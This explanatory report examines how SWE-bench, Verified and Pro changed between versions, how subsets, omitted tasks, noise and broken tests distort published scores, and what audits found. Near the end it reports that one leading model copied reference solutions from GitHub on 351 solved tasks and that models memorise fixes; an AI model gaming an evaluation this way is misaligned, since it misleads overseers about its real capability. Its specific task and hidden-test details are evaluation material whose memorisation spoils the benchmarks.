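# How coding benchmarks change between versions, and what that does to claims of AI progress

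## What a coding benchmark consists of and which parts can change

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems with software that grades the answers automatically. AI developers run a new model on the set and publish its pass rate, which is the percentage of problems it solves, normally with one attempt at each. Many companies use the same few benchmarks, so readers compare pass rates between models and track them over time to measure progress.

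This report refers most often to the SWE-bench family of benchmarks ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released the first version in October 2023 and described it in *SWE-bench* (2023). They built it from real faults that programmers had reported and fixed in public software. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. By February 2026, announcements of leading models routinely included scores on a later version, as OpenAI noted in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also used SWE-bench scores in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. In a later post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI warned that flawed benchmarks can misrepresent the case for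 a model's safety.

In those years, the benchmark's maintainers and others dropped tasks, rewrote instructions and tests, replaced the grading software and released new collections under similar names. The result is version drift, which here means a change over time in what a benchmark measures, caused by edits to its tasks, tests, grading code or running conditions, while its name stays the same or nearly so.

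### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench draws on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each project keeps its code and a history of changes in a repository. A user who finds a bug files a written report called an issue. A programmer who has a fix then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code that often includes new tests to show that the fix works. If the project's maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it into the repository.

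The task django__django-11099 began as an issue of this sort in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that two of Django's validators, which check whether a username is valid, wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break. Both used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few signs. The `$` matches the end of the username, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Grosse proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\Z` matches only the true end.

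The contributor who took up the issue kept only part of the proposal. After someone commented that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name, the contributor confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave alike in these validators and went back to `^`. The merged fix, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, changed one line in each validator.

Jimenez and colleagues turned pull requests like this one into tasks largely automatically. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. The changes to the program became the reference patch, or gold patch, an example of a correct solution. The changes to the test files became the hidden tests, which are used to grade the model's solution and which the model does not see. The researchers then ran the tests on the old code without and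 with the reference patch, and discarded any task in which the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

A model attempting the Django task receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes how two AI systems handled the task. Both found the right file and put Grosse's proposed pattern into both validators. One system then wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django settings, and a third that tested only the patterns. It submitted its patch without running Django's own tests. The other ran the 494 tests of Django's authentication code, all of which passed. The benchmark grades only the patch, so it gives no credit for more careful checking.

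The grade depends on how the repaired code behaves under two groups of tests, so a patch does not have to be identical to the reference patch, and neither system's patch is.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file hosted by the operating system project Debian, shows the tests in this case. Each validator has a test that passes only if the validator rejects every name on a list of bad usernames. One of those names is "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The old pattern accepts that name, so the test fails until the patch replaces the pattern.

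Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch. These tests catch patches that fix the reported fault but break something else. The same Django file includes pass-to-pass tests for passwords, which are unrelated to line breaks in usernames. One checks that the software rejects a password shorter than the minimum length.

The verifier, the code that grades a patch, restores the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch, runs the tests and searches the log for each test's outcome. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply. There is no partial credit, so a patch that repairs the fault but breaks one old test scores the same as no patch. Since `^` and `\A` are interchangeable in these validators,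 both systems' patches should pass wherever the reference patch does.

The Django repair is smaller than most. The average reference patch in SWE-bench edits about 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000 lines. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically only one test checks whether the reported fault is fixed.

### The parts that produce a score

A published pass rate depends on seven things: the task list, the instructions, the hidden tests, the verifier, the software environment, the scaffold, and the limits on the time and text the model may use. Any one of them can change while the other six stay the same.

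A model's score is the percentage of tasks in the benchmark's task list that it solves. Every task carries equal weight, so each task in a 500-task benchmark is worth 0.2 percentage points. Removing tasks that a model fails raises its score even if it solves no additional tasks.

The instructions are the text the model works from. In the original SWE-bench, this is the issue as users wrote it, including any omissions. In SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark from the data company Scale AI, people wrote a fuller specification for each task. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the tests of a sound task accept any solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all others. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions because they require details the instruction never states, while weak tests accept incorrect or incomplete solutions.

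Hidden tests can change with little outward sign. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* kept its name after some outdated tests were removed, including tests that required the year to be 2025, according to a change note dated February 9.

The verifier alone can determine whether a solution passes. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a correct solution had to edit a data file that the hidden tests also edited. The old verifier could not reconcile the two edits and recorded a failure, but Dan and colleagues' repaired verifier passed the same patch.

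The software environment is the operating system, Python version and supporting libraries under which the tests run. If a library is missing or has the wrong version, a test can fail even if the model's code is correct. Jimenez and colleagues originally set up one environment for each release of a project. In June 2024, according to the news list on the SWE-bench website, the team moved grading to Docker, a system that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Users of a benchmark also have to choose a version of the grading code. EvalScope, a toolkit for running AI benchmarks, specifies version 4.1.0 for SWE-bench Verified.

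The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions, such as opening a file, editing it and running a command. The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4's score on one version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Scaffolds also change between versions. The SWE-bench team runs many models in a deliberately plain scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to compare them on equal terms, but the SWE-bench site warns that results from mini-SWE-agent's 1.x and 2.x releases are "not necessarily comparable". The two series pass the model's commands to the computer differently, and the older one also set the model's randomness to zero where it could.

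Time and token budgets limit how long a model may work and how much text it may read or write (a token is a word or a piece of one). EvalScope's settings allow 30 minutes per task; Dan and colleagues allowed 50. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was still working at the 50-minute limit in 78 runs, but in 65 of them the patch it had written by then passed. More time could have fixed only the other 13, which would have raised the model's score on the 642 tasks by at most about two percentage points. Giving a model more text can lower its score. In the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of tasks when the researchers gave it up to 13,000 tokens of code and 1.22% with up to 50,000, because the additional files made the faulty lines harder to find.

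### The SWE-bench line

Five versions matter most for what follows.

| Version | Released | Makers | Tasks | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Princeton University and the University of Chicago | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python repositories |
| SWE-bench Lite | March 2024 | The SWE-bench team | 300 | A cheaper subset of self-contained repairs |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI with the SWE-bench team | 500 | A subset that software developers screened |
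| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | Scale AI | 731 public | Longer tasks from other repositories, in several programming languages |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | Scale AI and Reflection AI | 642 | A revision of the public Pro tasks |

The benchmarks with similar names are related to the original SWE-bench in different ways. Lite and Verified are selections from its 2,294 tasks. Pro uses the same format but none of the same tasks, and its 1,865 tasks include sets that Scale AI keeps private. Pro V2 keeps most of Pro's public tasks but alters many of them. The SWE-bench team has also released variants, including a multilingual set and one in which the issues contain images.

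### What a difference between two scores contains

Suppose a company reports 50% for last year's model and 66% for this year's, on a benchmark that its maintainers revised in between. The 16 points are the sum of three things:

difference in scores = change in the model + change in the benchmark + chance

An invented example shows how large the middle term can be. Version 1 of a benchmark has 120 tasks, and the old model solves 60 of them, or 50%. The maintainers discover that 20 tasks, all of which the old model failed, have tests no reasonable solution could pass. They delete these tasks and publish the remaining 100 as version 2. The old model still solves the same 60 tasks with the same patches, but its score rises ten percentage points to 60%.

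Now a new model arrives. It solves 66 of the 100 remaining tasks, and it would have failed the 20 broken ones as well.

| | Version 1 (120 tasks) | Version 2 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 solved: 50% | 60 solved: 60% |
| New model | 66 solved: 55% | 66 solved: 66% |

The company published only the top left and bottom right scores, which differ by 16 points. Going through the top right cell, the change of benchmark version accounts for ten of those points and the change of model for six. Going through the bottom left cell, the model accounts for five and the benchmark for eleven. Both splits are correct. They differ because the revision raised the two models' scores by different amounts, so the model's contribution has an exact size only for a specified version of the benchmark. The other two scores come from a matched re-run, in which the same models are run under the same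 conditions on the old and new versions, so that only the benchmark differs.

The example leaves out chance. A real model does not produce the same patch every time, so it may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Dan and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 on the same 642 tasks in two different scaffolds. It solved 15 tasks only in the first and 21 only in the second, but the totals differed by 0.9 points, which is well within what chance would produce. The uncertainty in a single score on this benchmark is often a few points. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 84.4% to 89.6%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for the effect of a maintainer rewriting the tests.

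A trend line of published scores usually plots each model's pass rate against its date, without recording the benchmark version. Any points added by a revision then steepen the slope and look like model improvement. In the invented example, the line rises 16 points between the two models, about three times the gain when both are tested on the same version. If the maintainers had tightened weak tests instead, the trend could have understated progress, and a better model might have shown none.

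## Scoring on part of the task list

In the invented example above, deleting 20 tasks that the old model had failed raised its score from 50% to 60%. The general relation is:

full score = subset score + share of tasks left out × (pass rate on those tasks − subset score)

In the example, 60 + 20/120 × (0 − 60) gives 50. The effect is large when the subset leaves out much of the list, or when the missing tasks are much harder or easier than the rest. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified each leave out more than three quarters of the original SWE-bench. Many published scores on Verified leave out another few percent of the tasks, usually noted only in a footnote.

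### How the makers cut Lite and Verified

Lite is the SWE-bench team's 300-task subset of the benchmark, which is cheaper to run than the full set. According to the SWE-bench site, the team removed tasks whose issue had fewer than 40 words, contained an image or an outside link, or referred to a specific commit or to another issue or pull request. It also removed tasks whose reference patch edited more than one file, created or deleted a file, or had more than three hunks (separate blocks of changed lines). Finally, it removed tasks whose tests check error messages and sampled the 300 from the rest.

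These filters favor small repairs, which makes Lite easier than the original, although the site describes it as preserving the original's difficulty spectrum. According to difficulty ratings that OpenAI later collected, about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the tasks in Lite.

OpenAI, by contrast, made Verified because some of the original tasks were nearly impossible to solve. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that the software ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning with the exact wording the project's developers chose. They settled on that wording in a pull request discussion that the model cannot read.

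To find such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how prone the fail-to-pass tests were to rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either scale, along with tasks that had other major problems. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

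That left about 539 tasks. OpenAI kept as many tasks rated at more than an hour as possible, then picked the rest at random to reach 500. The final set has 45 tasks rated at more than an hour and 196 rated at less than 15 minutes. Later audits showed that it still has faulty tasks.

### Fewer broken tasks or easier ones

In early August 2024, the best agent on the SWE-bench leaderboard scored 20% on the full set and the best on Lite scored 43%, though these may have been different agents. OpenAI compared the sets using a single system, GPT-4o in a scaffold called Agentless, which scored 16% on the full set and about twice that, 33.2%, on Verified. Its score rose less from Lite to Verified because Lite was already easier than the full set.

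A subset can raise scores by containing fewer broken tasks or more easy ones. To distinguish these causes, OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty rating and compared pass rates within each group. If a subset only has more easy tasks, the pass rate within each group should stay the same. Between the full set and Lite, the rates within groups stayed roughly the same. On Verified, they rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which have the most tasks. Removing unsolvable tasks at every level of difficulty would have this effect.

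By a rough estimate, the smaller share of long tasks in Verified explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points GPT-4o gained. Tasks that take less than an hour make up 77.8% of the full set and 91% of Verified. This difference would matter most if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks. Its 16% on the full set would then mean a pass rate of 20.6% on the shorter ones, and at that rate it would score 0.91 × 20.6, or 18.7%, on Verified. Among the shorter tasks, a shift toward those that take less than 15 minutes could explain some more of the gain.

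A similar calculation suggests that many of the removed tasks were solvable. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, which would give it about 10.5% on the full set if it had failed every removed task. It scored 16%, which implies that it passed about 8% of the removed tasks. These figures are approximate because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once on Verified, but they are consistent with its remark about an overzealous filter.

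### 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks

Verified has 500 tasks, but several well-known scores on it are based on fewer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT‑5. A note further down lists 23 tasks that the figure omits because their solutions did not run reliably on the company's computers. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* omits the same 23 tasks from GPT‑4.1's score.

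Other evaluators have had similar trouble. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of new models, says on its SWE-bench Verified page that such omissions are fairly common. Some tests need network access, and some old versions of a project clash with the libraries the task specifies.

| Scores | Tasks counted | Tasks left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, up to the launch of GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6% |
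| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, later releases | 500 | 0 | 0% |

Readers can calculate how far such an omission could move a score. If a model has a pass rate of *S* on *n* of *N* tasks, it solved *Sn* of them. It would have solved between none and all of the *N* − *n* missing tasks, so its score on the full list lies between *Sn*/*N* and (*Sn* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

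For GPT-5, *Sn* is 0.749 × 477, or 357.3 tasks. (No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.) Dividing by 500 gives a lower bound of 71.5%, and counting the 23 missing tasks as solved gives an upper bound of 76.1%. The range is 4.6 points wide whatever the score, because its width is the share of tasks left out. OpenAI calculated the lower bound for GPT-4.1, whose score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% when the missing tasks count as failures.

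The omission made the ranking uncertain in August 2025. Two days before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores used 477. GPT-5's published score was 0.4 points higher. On the full list, it could have been from 3 points behind to 1.6 ahead, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it solved.

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the company had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gave GPT-5's score in that release as 72.8%, which is within the bounds and below Opus 4.1's score. If GPT-5's results on the other 477 tasks had not changed, it solved about 7 of the 23 restored ones. This was a new run, so some of the drop could also be chance.

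Epoch estimates a much smaller effect from its own 16 omissions. On a leaderboard where all 500 tasks run, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% with the 16 tasks and 59.8% without them. The scores are close because GPT-5 mini must have solved about ten of the 16, nearly the same rate as on the rest. In Epoch's worst case, a model solves every other task and none of these, and the omission raises its score by 3.2 points. That is unlikely, since 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one run on the leaderboard.

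The estimate of 0.1 points comes from one model and one list of tasks, and it does not apply to OpenAI's list of 23 tasks. Small omissions also matter more near the top of the scale. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's archived SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 97.0%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. The next two models had 18 and 19 failures. An evaluator that could not run 16 of the tasks might rank the three differently. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Verified because the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems now score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

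### The record from 74.9% to 80.9%

In February 2026, OpenAI began its explanation of why it was giving up on Verified by noting that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first number matches GPT-5's launch score, which was on 477 tasks. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported the second as Claude Opus 4.5's score, and Anthropic scores its Claude 4 models on all 500 tasks. So OpenAI almost certainly compared a score on 477 tasks with a score on 500.

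Replacing GPT-5's published score with its bounds changes the six-point gain to between 4.8 and 9.4 points. Using its later score of 72.8% makes the gain 8.1 points. But with that score GPT-5 did not hold the 500-task record in August 2025, because Opus 4.1 was ahead with 74.5%. The rise from 74.5% to 80.9% is 6.4 points, so OpenAI's figure for the rise of the record is about right, even though its starting point came from a different task list.

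### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even a score on all 500 tasks is an estimate, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of such tasks would give.

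| Tasks | 95% margin at a pass rate of 50% | 95% margin at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,294 (full SWE-bench) | ±2.0 points | ±1.8 points |
| 500 (Verified) | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |
| 300 (Lite) | ±5.7 | ±4.9 |
| 51 (Hard split of Pro V2) | ±13.7 | ±11.9 |

In a single run, this error comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats these two sources separately. Someone who wants to know only how a model does on these 500 tasks can ignore the first source but not the second.

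In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs at individual Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness setting at zero. They concluded that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

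Total scores varied less in an earlier test, reported in *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of that name. Six runs of GPT-4 on Lite all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the tasks it solved changed a good deal from run to run. It solved about 54 of the 300 tasks in an average run, and 98 at least once across the six runs.

Two models' scores on the same tasks usually rise and fall together, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison looks at the difference task by task, so the shared difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it wherever practicable. The standard error (SE) of the difference between models A and B follows from

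SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

where *r* is the correlation between their results. Take two models that each score about 75% on Verified. If their results were unrelated, the 95% margin on the difference would be ±5.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 it is ±3.8.

Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the 642 tasks in Pro V2 in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. It solved 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi, so its score was 1.7 points higher in OpenCode, with a paired 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.2. If they had treated the two scores as independent, the interval would have been roughly −0.2 to 3.6, which includes zero. Even the paired result is weak evidence, because it was one of nine such comparisons, and one in twenty would exclude zero by chance if the scaffolds were equally good.

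Pairing helps only when both models have attempted the same tasks, the results for each task are available, and the two models' results are positively correlated. A 477-task score and a 500-task score cannot be paired directly. But OpenAI named the 23 tasks it left out, so anyone with another model's results for each task can drop the same 23 and compare the models on the other 477.

When models are scored on the same tasks, much of the remaining noise comes from variation in their answers, and repeated runs reduce it. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per question, and 3.5 times after averaging over five successive snapshots of the models in training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also describes averaging results over five trials.

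### Tasks chosen because models failed them

The tasks in Lite and Verified were chosen using rules and human judgment. Evaluators can also select the tasks that models get wrong, which is tempting when a benchmark is close to saturation. Dan and colleagues' systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the full Pro V2. To spread out the scores, the researchers made a Hard split of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

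A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it across runs. That gave 54 candidates, and experts removed three. Each of the remaining 51 had at least one successful run, so none is impossible.

The Hard split does more than stretch the scale. The middle column here follows from the other two:

| System | All 642 tasks | The other 591 | Hard split (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 99% | 98.0% |
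| GPT-6-Astra | 96.9% | 97% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 98% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 94% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 90% | 52.9% |

Gemini scores higher than Sonnet on the full task list but 29 points lower on the Hard split. Gemini failed 33 tasks, 21 of them in the Hard split. Sonnet failed about 44, but only 6 of them are in the split.

Gemini may be weaker at the most demanding work, but the way tasks were selected could also produce this pattern. Only failures by the five families used in the selection affected which tasks went into the split. Dan and colleagues do not say which families those were, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

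Chance can also make tasks look harder than they are. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of 600 equally difficult tasks will fail about 60 of them in its first run. If an evaluator collects these as the "hard" tasks, the first run scores 0% on them by construction. A second run by the same model would score about 90%, since these tasks are no harder than the others. Requiring failures from two families, as Dan and colleagues did, weakens this effect but does not remove it.

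The researchers edited 39 of the 51 instructions in their Hard split after choosing the tasks. If a model had failed a task because the instruction left something out, the edit may have removed the reason for calling that task hard.

The Hard split is also small, with only 51 tasks. Haiku solved 27 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 66%, five times as wide as on the full list. The four systems that lead on the full list solved between 45 and 50 of the Hard tasks, and Dan and colleagues consider those scores too close to rank the systems.

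Hard scores are most informative for comparing systems on the same 51 tasks, preferably systems whose results weren't used to choose those tasks. If maintainers later choose a new Hard split from the tasks that stronger models fail, an old model's Hard score could change by tens of points even though the model hasn't changed.

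## What audits found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

When leading models keep failing the same tasks, the tasks may be hard, or they may have faults that skill can't overcome. OpenAI investigated this twice in 2026. In February, it reported serious faults in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined and advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, it estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were also broken and withdrew that advice.

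### The February audit of Verified

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made success extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

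| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The counts of 49 and 26 appear in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI. The other counts follow from the percentages. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* confused the last two columns and gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark.

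The task pylint-4551 has a test of the first kind. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable marked as text.

The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If a model's solution has no function of that name, Python cannot load the test file and the task counts as failed, even if the diagram is exactly what the user asked for.

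In sympy-18199, the tests check features that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function leaves out 0 when 0 is a correct answer. The pull request fixed this fault and two others that users had reported separately, and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The model receives only the report about the missing 0, but the hidden tests cover all three repairs. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing 0 and then fail the tests for the other two faults.

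### What broken tasks do to a score

The effect on a pass rate depends on how many tasks are broken and how often models pass them anyway. If *b* is the share of broken tasks, *p* the pass rate on sound tasks and *g* the pass rate on broken ones, then

score = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bg*

For Verified, *b* is at least 82/500, or 16.4%. It could be higher, because the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks. If no model can pass a broken task, *g* is zero and no model can score above 83.6%.

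OpenAI had treated the record's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% as a sign that progress had slowed. If *g* is zero, dividing both scores by 0.836 gives pass rates on sound tasks of 89.6% and 96.8%, so the failure rate on those tasks fell from 10.4% to 3.2%. (Starting from 74.5%, the record on all 500 tasks, the first failure rate is 10.9%.) The leading models would then have eliminated more than two thirds of their remaining failures in half a year, which looks far less like a slowdown. The score would have risen slowly because it was close to its ceiling of 83.6%.

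This reading depends heavily on the assumption that models pass no broken tasks. OpenAI had evidence against that assumption, because its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 broken tasks, GPT-5.2's *g* was 38%. The table shows what the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would mean for several values of *g*.

| *g*, earlier model | *g*, later model | Failures on sound tasks, earlier | Failures on sound tasks, later |
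|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| 38% | 38% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| 0% | 38% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

If *g* is the same for both models, the pass rate on sound tasks rises by 7.2 points. A higher *g* means more failures on sound tasks, so the same gain removes a smaller share of them, half when *g* is 20% and two fifths when it is 38%.

In the last row, the later model has made no progress on sound tasks. A six-point rise on Verified is 30 tasks, so 31 extra passes on broken tasks would account for all of it. This row is only an illustration, because it combines Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% with GPT-5.2's 31 passes. But it shows that the two total scores are consistent with anything from rapid improvement to none.

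Later results show that *g* is above zero for the newest models. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard. Even if all 15 were broken tasks, it passed the other 67 broken tasks, so its *g* is at least 82%. Either the newest models can pass most of the tasks that OpenAI called nearly impossible, or the engineers were wrong about some of them.

To separate *p* from *g*, evaluators need results for each task and a list of the broken ones. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. That second score would estimate *p*.

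Aggarwal and Hu (2026) made such a separation in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* by giving two language models the issue and hidden tests for each task and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The models rated the tests from 1 (fair) to 4 (very unfair), and a task was flagged if both rated it 3 or higher. In a trial on 206 tasks whose fairness was known from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones.

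The method flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. On average, the 30 best public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. With these figures for *g* and *p*, the formula gives a score of 74.7%, close to the submissions' actual average of 74.4%.

Flagged tasks are also harder on average, which could explain part of the gap between 31% and 88%. Aggarwal and Hu therefore compared tasks with the same difficulty rating. Among tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of flagged tasks and 93% of the others. The gap was just as wide at the other difficulty levels, so difficulty explains little of the overall gap.

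They also had a language model loosen the tests for flagged tasks, and 61% of the rejected patches they tried to re-grade then passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests can also pass faulty solutions. The submissions date from May 2025 to February 2026, and averages over all of them do not show whether *g* rose during that time.

### The July audit of Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February because its tasks are larger and more varied and models seemed to have memorized less of it. The best score on its 731 public tasks was already rising by then. In July, OpenAI noted that the score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

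For the July audit, an automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with the models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests, read nearby code and study how models had failed. Access to the repository matters because existing code can clarify details that the instructions don't specify. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged to be broken.

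In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30%.

The company sorted the faults into four groups. Two, overly strict tests and instructions that omit something the tests require, are the main faults from February under new names. A third is misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

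The remaining fault, weak tests, raises scores, while the other three lower them. The "30% broken" figure therefore combines tasks that are unfairly hard with tasks that are unfairly easy, so it does not show whether Pro's scores are too low or too high overall.

OpenAI traced the faults to the way both benchmarks were built. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, often after long discussions with other contributors. They have no reason to make the tests accept every other valid solution. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it named no replacement but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

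### How models pass broken tasks

If 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must get at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, so it passed at least 34% of them. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 58% of the broken ones.

The minimum number of broken tasks the model passed depends on which review is right. A score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 of the broken ones, or 28%. If 249 are broken, it passed at least 105 of them, or 42%.

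Weak tests are the simplest explanation for how the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. For 9.4% of Pro's tasks (about 69), the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault more often than any other. If the model passed all of these, it needed to pass only 36 of the other 180 broken tasks (20%) to reach 105. Weak tests could therefore account for about two thirds of the 105.

A model can also guess what an overly strict test requires. If it knows a project's habits, it may often choose the same name or wording as the project's developers. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in their trial where the tests required an arbitrary detail, such as an exact error message, and nearly all the top submissions passed anyway. Glaese told Latent Space that Verified had started to measure how well agents guess function names.

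Some models have seen the original fixes for the tasks they are tested on. They may remember a fix from training, and OpenAI's memorization tests found many examples of this in Verified and a few milder ones in Pro. They may also find the fix while working on the task. Dan and colleagues reported that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

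The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks, in which case passing them needs no special explanation.

Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in Pro's scores, however. Even if the model with 23.3% passed none of them and the model with 80.3% passed them all, they would contribute only 30 of the 57 points. The other 27 would have to come from sound tasks, where the pass rate would have risen by at least 39 points. Some of that gain could still come from copied answers, which also work on sound tasks. On Verified, the rise that OpenAI described was only six points, so broken tasks could account for all of it.

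### How reliable the counts are

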